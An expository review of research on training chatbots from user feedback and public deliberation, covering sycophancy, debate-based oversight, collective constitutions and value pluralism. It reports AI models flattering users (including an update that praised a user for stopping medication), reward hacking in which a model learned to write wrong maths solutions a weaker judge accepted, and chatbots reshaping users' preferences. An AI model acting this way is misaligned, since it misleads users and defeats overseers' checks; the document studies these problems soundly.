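*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from similar material. The researchers used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected on a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint included in its prompt or from the original request alone. The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate the rewrites. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short written questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

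| Logs and model | MT-Bench: without → with complaint | WildBench: without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the model learns to guess at unstated wishes, because a rewrite responds to the first request but includes something the user asked for only later. Guessing is useful when a request is vague, but it can lead the model away from instructions that were already complete.

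Finding the complaints is also hard. Liu and colleagues labelled 108 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to mark every message in them that contained feedback. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked contained none.

Wang and colleagues improved WildBench scores by training on pairs of replies. The rejected reply in each pair is one a user complained about, and the preferred reply is a new one written by the current model. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method created its preferred replies in the same way but used the model's own replies as the rejected ones, and it reached only 48.9 with a similar amount of data. Replies that users complained about therefore seem to make better negative examples than the model's own replies. However, the replies users complained about came from older OpenAI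 models, so part of the gain could come from learning to avoid those models' style.

### When users thank the model for failing

These experiments used existing logs, except for the tests with simulated users. A model that learned continuously would be trained on reactions to its own earlier mistakes. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using two very small Qwen3 models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters). Each day a model attempted new tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covered 127 runs lasting up to a year, all with simulated users.

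In an online shop, the score of a model that learned from true outcomes rose from 13 points to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work improved and then declined. Kongsilp also tried using a separate model to read the shopper's reaction. In three of five runs, the score collapsed after the first night because that separate model had counted one to three polite goodbyes as approval. For example, one shopper warmly thanked the shopping model for trying and left, though it had bought them nothing.

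Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and learns nothing if not. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs were close to the true-outcome score after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22 points. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't obviously explain the decline. The runs had only about two lessons a day, and Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

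The results were worse in customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking. In about 80% of the conversations the model learned from, it had failed but the customer had thanked it. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from true successes, so misplaced thanks don't fully explain the drop. These models are tiny, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a large chatbot may not get worse as quickly. But a large chatbot still couldn't learn from customers' reactions what the customers didn't know.

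### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Training on users' reactions encourages it because people enjoy agreement and praise, and often can't tell whether an answer is right. A slight preference for flattery is enough, because training with a low β magnifies small majorities. If people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 55 times in 100, and the starting model was equally likely to write either, a model trained to the optimum with β at 0.1 would flatter people about 88% of the time.

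Paid annotators, like users, sometimes prefer agreeable answers to truthful ones. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants gave up correct answers when users expressed doubt, and praised a text more when users said they had written it. In Anthropic's preference data, people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a truthful one. Users have even more reason to choose the sycophantic answer, because they are asking about their own work or quarrels.

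In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had praised trivial messages extravagantly and congratulated a user who reported stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI said this happened because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The update reached the public because, as OpenAI admitted, the company hadn't tested adequately for sycophancy and had set aside testers' concerns.

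Later tests found the problem beyond that one update. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, reported sycophancy in 58% of cases across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models answering mathematical and medical questions, though this figure includes cases where a user's pressure moved the model towards the correct answer. In 2026, MIT researchers reported that adapting an assistant to one person over many sessions can make it more likely to validate that person's feelings and conduct. This is a direct concern for methods such as RLHI, which add a description of the user to the prompt.

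The evidence on how sycophancy affects users is mixed. In a randomised study from 2024, María Victoria Carro found that people trusted a sycophantic assistant less, even when they could check its answers. Flattery that wins a thumbs-up may therefore still reduce users' trust. Press investigations in 2025 described people who developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, though such cases can't establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it. In a 2026 paper, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington used a mathematical model to show that a sycophantic assistant could draw even a perfectly rational user into a false belief, and that warning the user wouldn't fully prevent it. The result doesn't measure how real users behave.

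### Changing the preferences it learns from

A model can earn more approval by giving better answers or by changing what people approve of. Suppose a writer likes 70% of a chatbot's flattering comments on her drafts and 60% of its frank ones. The chatbot adapts by flattering her more, and after some months she finds frankness rude and likes only 40% of the frank comments. The gap in the logs has grown from 10 points to 30. A developer would conclude that she strongly prefers flattery, although the chatbot produced most of that preference.

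In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue against any method that treats preferences as fixed targets. They cite psychological research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also have preferences at several levels, such as a passing wish for comfort and a lasting commitment to becoming a better writer, and a chatbot can satisfy one in a way that undermines another. Kanwal and Tran want developers to control how AI influences people's preferences, so that people aren't manipulated and would endorse the changes on reflection.

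Their paper is conceptual and tests no chatbot. It accepts some kinds of influence, since schools and public health campaigns also change what people want. Deciding which changes are acceptable is difficult, and the user's current approval can't settle the question because the influence may have produced it. The experiments on personalisation can't reveal the problem either. In the study by Kleine Buening and colleagues, simulated users changed their tastes only when the researchers told them to. A better test would randomly assign real users to a flattering or a frank chatbot for several months, then ask both groups to judge the same set of comments.

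### What reactions can teach

Users' reactions are good evidence about things users can judge for themselves. The nervous speaker knows whether she understood the reply, whether its tone upset her and whether she still needs a plan for the evening. A company can learn this from far more people than it could hire. Jin and colleagues, as well as Peng and colleagues, found that with the same amount of data, feedback from many users produced a better model than feedback from a few (1,268 users versus ten in the RLHI experiment).

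Users' reactions, like ratings given on the spot, miss harm that comes later. If a user thanks the model for bad advice about a sedative and is harmed by following it that night, the log contains only her thanks.

Harm to other people is even harder to detect, because the user may be pleased with the response that causes it. Someone who gets help writing a cruel message to his sister has no reason to complain, and she isn't in the conversation. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with improper requests.

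The logs also omit non-users, as Dai pointed out about usage data in general. WildChat's users got free access in return for their data, a trade that people with private problems or a distrust of AI may have refused. Satisfied regulars contribute hundreds of messages, while someone who leaves after one insulting answer leaves no reaction in the logs. More conversations of the same kind would describe the people who stayed more precisely but would not fill this gap.

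### Proposed repairs

Ignoring unclear reactions is the repair with the most direct support, though Kongsilp's results show that it leaves few lessons and doesn't prevent a later decline. Kongsilp also recommends learning from a user's verdict only if the user could check the result. A coding assistant could trust a complaint that a program crashes, but it should test the program before trusting a compliment. Kongsilp also proposes, but hasn't tested, learning from later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, which could reveal some failures that nobody noticed at first.

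To reduce sycophancy, developers can add training examples in which the model disagrees with a user's false claim. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that this reduced sycophancy on new prompts without harming general performance. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia derived a correction that lowers the reward for unwarranted agreement. By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, but this doesn't show which change in training caused the drop.

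Developers can also use written principles to decide which reactions to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that shows the model a user's follow-up, so that it could discount a demand for flattery or dangerous help. They didn't test this, but judging by the refusal results from Peng and colleagues, it could have a large effect and might overshoot. Principles could protect the sister from the cruel message, but a developer would still have to ask her and other non-users to find out what they think.

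## Does deliberation give a better signal than quick judgements?

Developers who ask people directly for their views must decide how much thought to ask for. Most annotators answer alone and within minutes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that such answers are a poor guide to what people value. They expected direct answers to come mostly from fast, intuitive judgement, which is prone to biases such as favouring one's own group. People may also lack the necessary knowledge or be unable to follow the reasoning a hard question requires. They wanted training to also target what people conclude after slower thought. For example, a developer could ask which of two answers someone prefers in light of a given argument.

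Irving and Askell's ideal target is the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding their own biases, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They weren't sure that it is well defined for real people, and they expected people to still disagree on some questions after reaching it. Their proposal requires only that considering reasons brings people's answers closer to this ideal. Considering reasons could do the opposite if people are better at defending a bias than at noticing it, so Irving and Askell called for experiments.

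### The debate proposal

Irving and Askell's main example of such a method is debate, which Irving proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers reward the winner, so the training signal is the judge's verdict after reading both sides.

Suppose a user asks two AI systems where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without already knowing anything about passports. If both systems argue well, the judge can also learn from what they leave out, because the first system would have raised a stronger objection to Bali if it had one.

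Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and it also depends on the judge. Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. A judge who will drop a bias once somebody points it out rewards systems for pointing it out, while a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed rewards systems for confirming it. They suspected that debate would work only if judges were above some threshold of ability, and they didn't know whether people are above it.

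Language models in 2019 couldn't argue well enough to test debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the two debaters and the judge. They had tried a few informal debates. In one, two experts in theoretical computer science argued before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell worried that such experiments might make debate look better than it is, since human debaters may be bad at lying. The experiments also need questions with known answers, which rules out most disputes about values.

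### What the debate experiments found

Early results were disappointing. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that showing people one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer didn't make them more accurate. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments. Under the ordinary scoring rule, judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them.

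Those judges could look at the text themselves for a few minutes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the debaters selected. They were right 84% of the time with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, and 74% of the time with a single human adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and a single adviser.

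A single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also compared debate with letting an AI judge answer alone, and the results were mixed when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Much of debate's benefit may come from reading both sides rather than from the exchange between them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge answered 56.7% of hard questions correctly with one adviser, 62.0% with a separate adviser for each answer, and 65.7% with a debate.

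More recent studies chose questions on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After sessions with a single AI adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. For the sceptics alone, debate's advantage was 4.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance. People changed their answers less often in debates (24–28%) than in sessions with an adviser (35–38%), but the changes they made after debates were more accurate.

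Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific topics. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Part of that rise may not be learning, because guessing the second time would also have moved accuracy towards 50%. But another group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, which guessing can't explain, although this gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

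People in that other group then discussed the question for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy afterwards was 62.2%, so the discussion didn't improve it. Carro and colleagues also calculated that, without any discussion, the groups would have been right 62.5% of the time by simple majority vote and 65.3% of the time if votes were weighted by confidence. They conclude that voting produced the largest gains, but simple voting started from a lower baseline and reached about the same accuracy as discussion. In this study, considering opposing arguments helped, but discussing them made little difference.

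Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used debate to train a model, though without human judges (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). A Gemini model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and also criticised them, and a weaker model judged which side was right. With ordinary AI feedback, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Debate largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But debate needed a word limit, because the judge favoured length. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time.

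All these experiments used questions with a correct answer. They support Irving and Askell's claim that reasons can improve on a first reaction, at least when the reasons come from both sides, but they can't show that this holds for questions such as whether a chatbot should be blunt with a frightened person.

### Four procedures that people call deliberation

Developers who want considered judgements about values have used several procedures under the same name. They produce different data.

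| Procedure | What people do | What data comes out | How it can reach a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reflection | Think about an answer alone and explain their choice | Rankings with written reasons | Preference training, or changes to written rules |
| Voting on statements | Agree or disagree with rules that others propose | The level of support for each rule | Popular rules become principles for AI feedback |
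| Discussion | Exchange reasons, then decide together or separately | Votes before and after, a transcript, perhaps a shared norm | Developers use the votes as labels or turn the norm into a rule |
| AI-mediated discussion | Send opinions to a model and criticise its drafts | Drafts, criticisms and a final statement | The statement becomes a rule, or the criticisms train the mediator |

Only the last two let people respond to one another. In a vote, an autistic participant who objects to the statement "autism makes you smart" can only add one "disagree", but in a discussion she can explain why it demeans her, and the others can learn from her explanation and change their minds.

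### A public vote that trained a model

The best-documented case in which public input reached a trained model relied on voting. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults for rules that a chatbot should follow. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used the software Polis to vote on short statements, and had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

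The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The effective cutoff was about 0.72, so this statement would fail, even though about three quarters of all participants would have supported it, given the groups' sizes. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as instructions, for example changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

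*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection only partly applies, because under the scoring method a majority can't impose a rule that the other opinion group rejects. But the method protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form a group. A rule that offends 10% of people, spread evenly across both groups, scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and passes.

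Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, though the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

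So public input changed a model, but this doesn't show that deliberation did. Participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them, and the study compared their input with rules Anthropic had chosen, not with the same people's quick ratings of answers. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its new principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

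### Reasons that changed a rulebook

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each privately review five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers using the rules in the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the largest gaps concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

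The participants never read the Model Spec, so that figure doesn't measure their support for it. GPT-5 Thinking had to interpret vague rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences the model had already learned from people.

The reasons people gave were more useful where people and the model disagreed. A researcher who read the explanations inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. An automated analysis had missed this. OpenAI turned such findings into proposed changes, adopted some after internal review, and rejected or postponed others. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

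The study changed the Model Spec but did not report training a new model. The changes may still affect how models are trained, because OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation. OpenAI said that participants had judged examples in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate.

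### Drafting a common statement

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, is the best-known attempt at AI-mediated discussion. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair norms are ones people could accept in free discussion. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to choose a statement with broad support. Members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

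In experiments in Britain, participants tended to prefer the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers used people's judgements to train a model to mediate, but they did not use the groups' conclusions about politics to shape another chatbot's values. A developer could use such statements as principles for AI feedback, but it would take a further experiment to learn how they affect a model.

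### Mapping which values people consider wiser

In a 2024 study, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to record the values behind people's choices. A chatbot interviewed Americans about how a model should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in her situation and summarised each answer on a card. One card might be about helping her think through her own beliefs, and another about making sure she has someone to turn to.

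Participants then read about a person who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each "yes" added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows form a moral graph. The best-supported values for a given situation are those that many people see as an improvement on others, so a value can rank highly even if few people mentioned it at first. The study produced a graph that developers could use for training, but no trained model.

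The same three researchers contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which explains why they think rankings aren't enough. Suppose one community ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks them the other way round. The rankings make this look like a difference in taste. But the communities have reasons for their rankings, perhaps the search for truth and the protection of human dignity, and they could discuss and revise those reasons. Edelman and colleagues admit that richer models of value are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

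### What "deliberative alignment" means

OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" is a training method in which a model deliberates, rather than a group of people. Developers give the model the company's written safety rules and have it reason about how they apply to a request. A judging model, also given the rules, selects good examples. The developers then train the model on this reasoning with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply them itself. Afterwards, they train it with reinforcement learning, again using a judge that is given the rules.

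This method can make a model better at applying a rule, for example by noticing that a harmless-looking request hides a dangerous one. But it gives no evidence that the rule is right or that the public accepts it. The two kinds of deliberation could be combined, with people discussing what the rules should be and the model learning to reason about them.

### Better in what sense?

A considered judgement might be better because it is more stable. If a person gives the same answer next month, or when the question is reworded, a developer has more reason to train on it. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this by asking some people a related question after the debate. These people answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI acknowledged that its method couldn't show how people's principles shift over time. There is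 little evidence for or against considered judgements being more stable.

There is a stronger case that deliberation provides more information than quick judgements do. A person who explains her ranking of four answers may show that she disliked one for its politics and another for its length, whereas the ranking alone shows only which ones she preferred. Explanations would also help separate the causes of disagreement that ordinary ratings mix together, such as misreading and differences in values.

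When people agree more after discussion, it can be hard to tell whether their judgements have improved. The researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project agreed far more often after discussing their comparisons. Some had probably noticed mistakes, but they were also colleagues with a shared idea of a good summary, so they may not be a good guide to how strangers would settle a question about abortion. Irving and Askell point out that combining judgements strengthens whatever tendency people start with. A majority of three independent judges is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

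A public process may also be worth having for its legitimacy, even if it barely changes the model's behaviour. Coyne's two conditions for authority are a representative group and a promise to be bound by its choices. Huang and colleagues came close to meeting the first, at least for American adults. OpenAI didn't meet the second. It kept the final decision and said it was less likely to change rules at the higher levels of the Spec, so its study is better evidence of consultation than of public control.

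Moral correctness is the hardest meaning of "better" to test, because there is no list of correct answers to check against. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a society that comes to reject slavery. A record of preferences shows only that they changed, and calling the change progress requires a moral reason. Evidence that debate corrects beliefs about COVID-19 makes it somewhat more plausible that debate could correct moral mistakes based on false factual beliefs. It provides much less evidence about disagreements that remain when everyone accepts the same facts.

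None of these projects directly tested deliberation as a training signal, so their results can't establish that it produces a better model than quick ratings do. A direct test would randomly assign people to rate answers quickly, rate them after reading arguments on both sides, or discuss them before rating. Researchers would then train copies of the same model on equal amounts of data from each group. New participants would compare the trained models, and the original participants would repeat their judgements a month later.

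### Objections to training on considered views

Discussion favours people who argue well. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes involved an honest debater who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A participant who is right but inarticulate could lose a discussion about values in the same way, and there would be no known correct answer to reveal the mistake. A good coordinator and written contributions can help, although writing favours the educated. With quick ratings, everyone counts equally. Developers could keep that advantage by collecting private ratings before a discussion and comparing them with the outcome.

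The group may also agree because its members conform. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the panel had to reach a consensus, members in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time and members of the majority 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, minority members changed their answers more often when their starting belief was false than when it was true. These results are for AI judges. The study's human groups didn't have to agree, and their average accuracy didn't change, though some members may have become more accurate and others less. Anonymous votes after a discussion would show whether people still hold the view that the group endorsed.

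A mediating AI could steer the result through what it includes in a draft. Rahman and colleagues found that people are easily misled when they hear from only one system. When that system wrongly contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge kept the correct answer only 49.3% of the time. The Habermas Machine doesn't argue for a side, and participants can criticise its drafts. But a system trained to win broad support may learn to write vague statements, much as a chatbot trained to win approval may learn to flatter. Researchers could test for steering by giving the same opinions to several models and a human mediator. If the resulting statements differed on substance, the outcome would depend partly on the choice of mediator.

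Finally, people may invent reasons for a judgement they have already made. Someone might immediately dislike the blunt reply to the nervous speaker, then explain that telling people to stop overthinking makes panic worse. If she learned that this was false and still disliked the reply, her explanation wasn't the real basis for her judgement, and a rule built on it would train the model on the wrong reason. Irving and Askell accept that people rely on intuition and emotion, but argue that a debate can still make sense for such a judge. Their argument works for methods that train on the verdict. Methods that train on the reasons, such as moral graphs or rules drawn from written explanations, also need to check whether a person's judgement changes when a fact she cites is corrected.

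## Would ideal reasoners agree, or do values depend on social context?

Some people who want to train AI on considered judgements hope that people would agree about values if they knew enough and thought for long enough. Critics think that people get many of their values from their society, so a good deal of disagreement would remain however long they thought. The two sides are often arguing about different claims.

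An invented case helps distinguish the claims. A woman of 82 lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. Her daughter wants to move her into a care home, but her son says this would be abandoning her. The daughter asks a chatbot whether her brother is right. The family could live in either of two towns in different countries. In Alder, people expect adult children to take in a frail parent, and relatives would stop visiting a daughter who refused. In Birch, old people dread becoming a burden, and if the daughter gave up her job to care for her mother, friends would ask her why.

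### Three separate claims

Rational convergence is the claim that people reasoning under ideal conditions would come to agree on values. If it is true, Alder and Birch would eventually give this daughter the same advice. A more modest claim is that what a person thinks after reflection is better evidence of her own values than her first reaction. A further recommendation is that developers train AI on reflective judgements.

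A developer can follow the recommendation without believing in convergence. Suppose 60% of people in Alder and 40% in Birch say at first that the son is right, though many change their minds within days. They then visit care homes, talk to people who have looked after a parent, and think for a month. Afterwards, 80% in Alder and 20% in Birch side with the son, and nearly everyone in both towns gives the same answer a year later. The later answers are probably better evidence of what each person values, although the gap between the towns grew from 20 percentage points to 60. A developer could sensibly train on them, but would need a way to handle the disagreement.

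Convergence wouldn't be enough to justify the recommendation either. Even if people with unlimited time would agree, an annotator with one afternoon might move further from the view they would share because she heard only half the arguments. Irving and Askell expected some disagreement to remain even after ideal reflection, so their proposal did not depend on convergence.

### The case for correcting what people want now

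The best-known idealising proposal for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want under better conditions, instead of doing what they ask for now. Yudkowsky described the target as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we hope to be, and had grown up together for longer. "Extrapolated" refers to predicting how people's wishes would change, and "coherent" means the AI would act only on wishes on which those predictions agree.

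Each condition could change what the family wants. If the daughter knew more, she might learn that her mother has been lonely for years. If she thought faster, she could work out what would happen if she fell ill while caring for her mother. The son might wish he cared less about gossip. The last condition is partly social, since it imagines people influencing one another for longer. After all this, the family might agree only that somebody should ask the mother what she wants, and the AI would have a mandate for that and little else.

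A person can actually attempt reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls named in 1971. She compares her judgements about particular cases with the general principles she accepts. Where they conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until they fit together. For example, the daughter may believe that children must always look after their parents, but also that a friend owes nothing to the father who beat him. She could narrow the principle to parents who treated their children decently, or change her mind about her friend. Her brother might start from other judgements and end with a different but equally consistent set, so the method doesn't guarantee agreement.

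The argument for some correction of this kind is strong, because people's preferences contain mistakes. If the daughter prefers a particular home because she wrongly believes it has a nurse on duty at night, a good adviser would help her get what she would want if she knew the truth. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept this and favour models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. But they think it unlikely that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

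Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe changes in preferences that aren't corrections. A year of looking after her mother might lead the daughter to value family more and her career less. She would know what caring is like, but the change in her values need not come from better information. People also adapt to what is available to them, so a mother who has never had a choice may say she is content.

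Anyone who wants to idealise people's preferences by removing distortions must first decide what counts as a distortion. Edelman and colleagues point out that we can't decide this from a record of preferences, because addiction, impulse and social pressure all influence what people choose. The son's fear of gossip might be a distortion to correct or a proper concern for his family's good name, and Alder and Birch would probably disagree about which it is.

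### Dropping the Axiom of Rational Convergence

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much thinking about AI alignment relies, often implicitly, on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at the same values. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they are giving their own opinions. They propose dropping the assumption, which they compare to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's assumption got consistent geometries of curved surfaces, and Leibo and colleagues want to see what approach to AI safety results from not assuming convergence.

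They also doubt that the axiom is true, because many disagreements persist among educated, well-informed people with plenty of time to think. This evidence can't refute a claim about ideal conditions, which nobody has experienced, but it does show the danger of building an AI system that will be safe only if people eventually agree.

Leibo and colleagues explain the alternative with two terms from the blogger Scott Alexander. A "mistake theorist" would assume that the son or the daughter has overlooked a fact or an argument, and would look for it. A "conflict theorist" would accept that they may want incompatible things and look for an arrangement both can live with. Leibo and colleagues favour conflict theory, though without Alexander's emphasis on domination by the powerful. They point out that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people cooperate without sharing values. They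 therefore want developers to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values, because the latter question assumes that people share one consistent set of values.

The argument gets harder to accept when they reject much of the distinction between fact and opinion, holding that the standards for good evidence are themselves cultural norms. But they later take a more workable position, separating disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Whether the mother is likely to fall again is a medical question, and a chatbot shouldn't give Alder and Birch different answers to it because their customs differ.

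### Why important rules are hard to recognise

Leibo and colleagues use the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" and "thick" morality. Thin morality consists of principles that people in many cultures could recognise, such as avoiding harm and being fair. Thick morality is the detailed code of a particular community, with its ideas of honour, duty or piety. The brother and sister share the thin principle that they should treat their mother well, but thin morality doesn't settle their disagreement about whether paying a stranger to wash her is a way of caring for her or a disgrace.

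People who have grown up with a rule find it hard to tell which kind it is. A child in Alder might learn to share food with guests, take in her parents and never wear yellow to a funeral. If neighbours disapprove equally when someone breaks any of these rules, their disapproval won't show her which ones the town depends on. Researchers call a rule "silly" if its content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, and the funeral rule may be one. Leibo and colleagues conclude that designers who try to write universal principles will include parts of their own thick morality without noticing. "Respect the mother's independence" may sound neutral to a designer from Birch but not to one from Alder.

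Leibo and colleagues cite research on traditional technology, which shows that people can use an inherited technique, and even improve it, without understanding why it works. They reason that if people don't understand the techniques they live by, they probably don't understand the rules that let them cooperate either. This is plausible but indirect, and it shows only that the important rules are hard to recognise for the people who live by them. People in Alder can also study other towns, or see what happens when a rule lapses. If a care home opened and its residents did well, some families would learn that the town could survive without the old rule.

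The same researchers think that society forms people's preferences as well as their rules. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) develop the underlying theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Leibo has given the example of a person who hears rock music at home and goes to concerts with friends, concludes that he is the kind of person who likes rock, and so chooses to listen to more of it. Biology also affects what people want, though the theory covers this less.

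If this account is right, Birch will have helped form even the preferences the daughter finds by reflecting alone. But the origin of a value doesn't show whether it is good. She may be right that old people should decide where they live, even if she learned it from Birch.

### Four principles for design

Leibo and colleagues want developers to aim for appropriate behaviour, which they define as fitting the norms of a particular setting. A rude joke may suit a comedy-writing assistant but not a technical support line. They base four design principles on this idea.

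Contextual grounding means giving the system information about the situation it is in. A chatbot that receives only the daughter's message has no information about which town she lives in, whether her brother is reading over her shoulder or how her relatives would react. Leibo and colleagues attribute much of chatbots' blandness to this lack of information, which leads developers to make them behave in ways that would be safe in the least forgiving setting. Their remedy requires personal data, so they also call for strict controls on its use, such as processing it on the user's own device.

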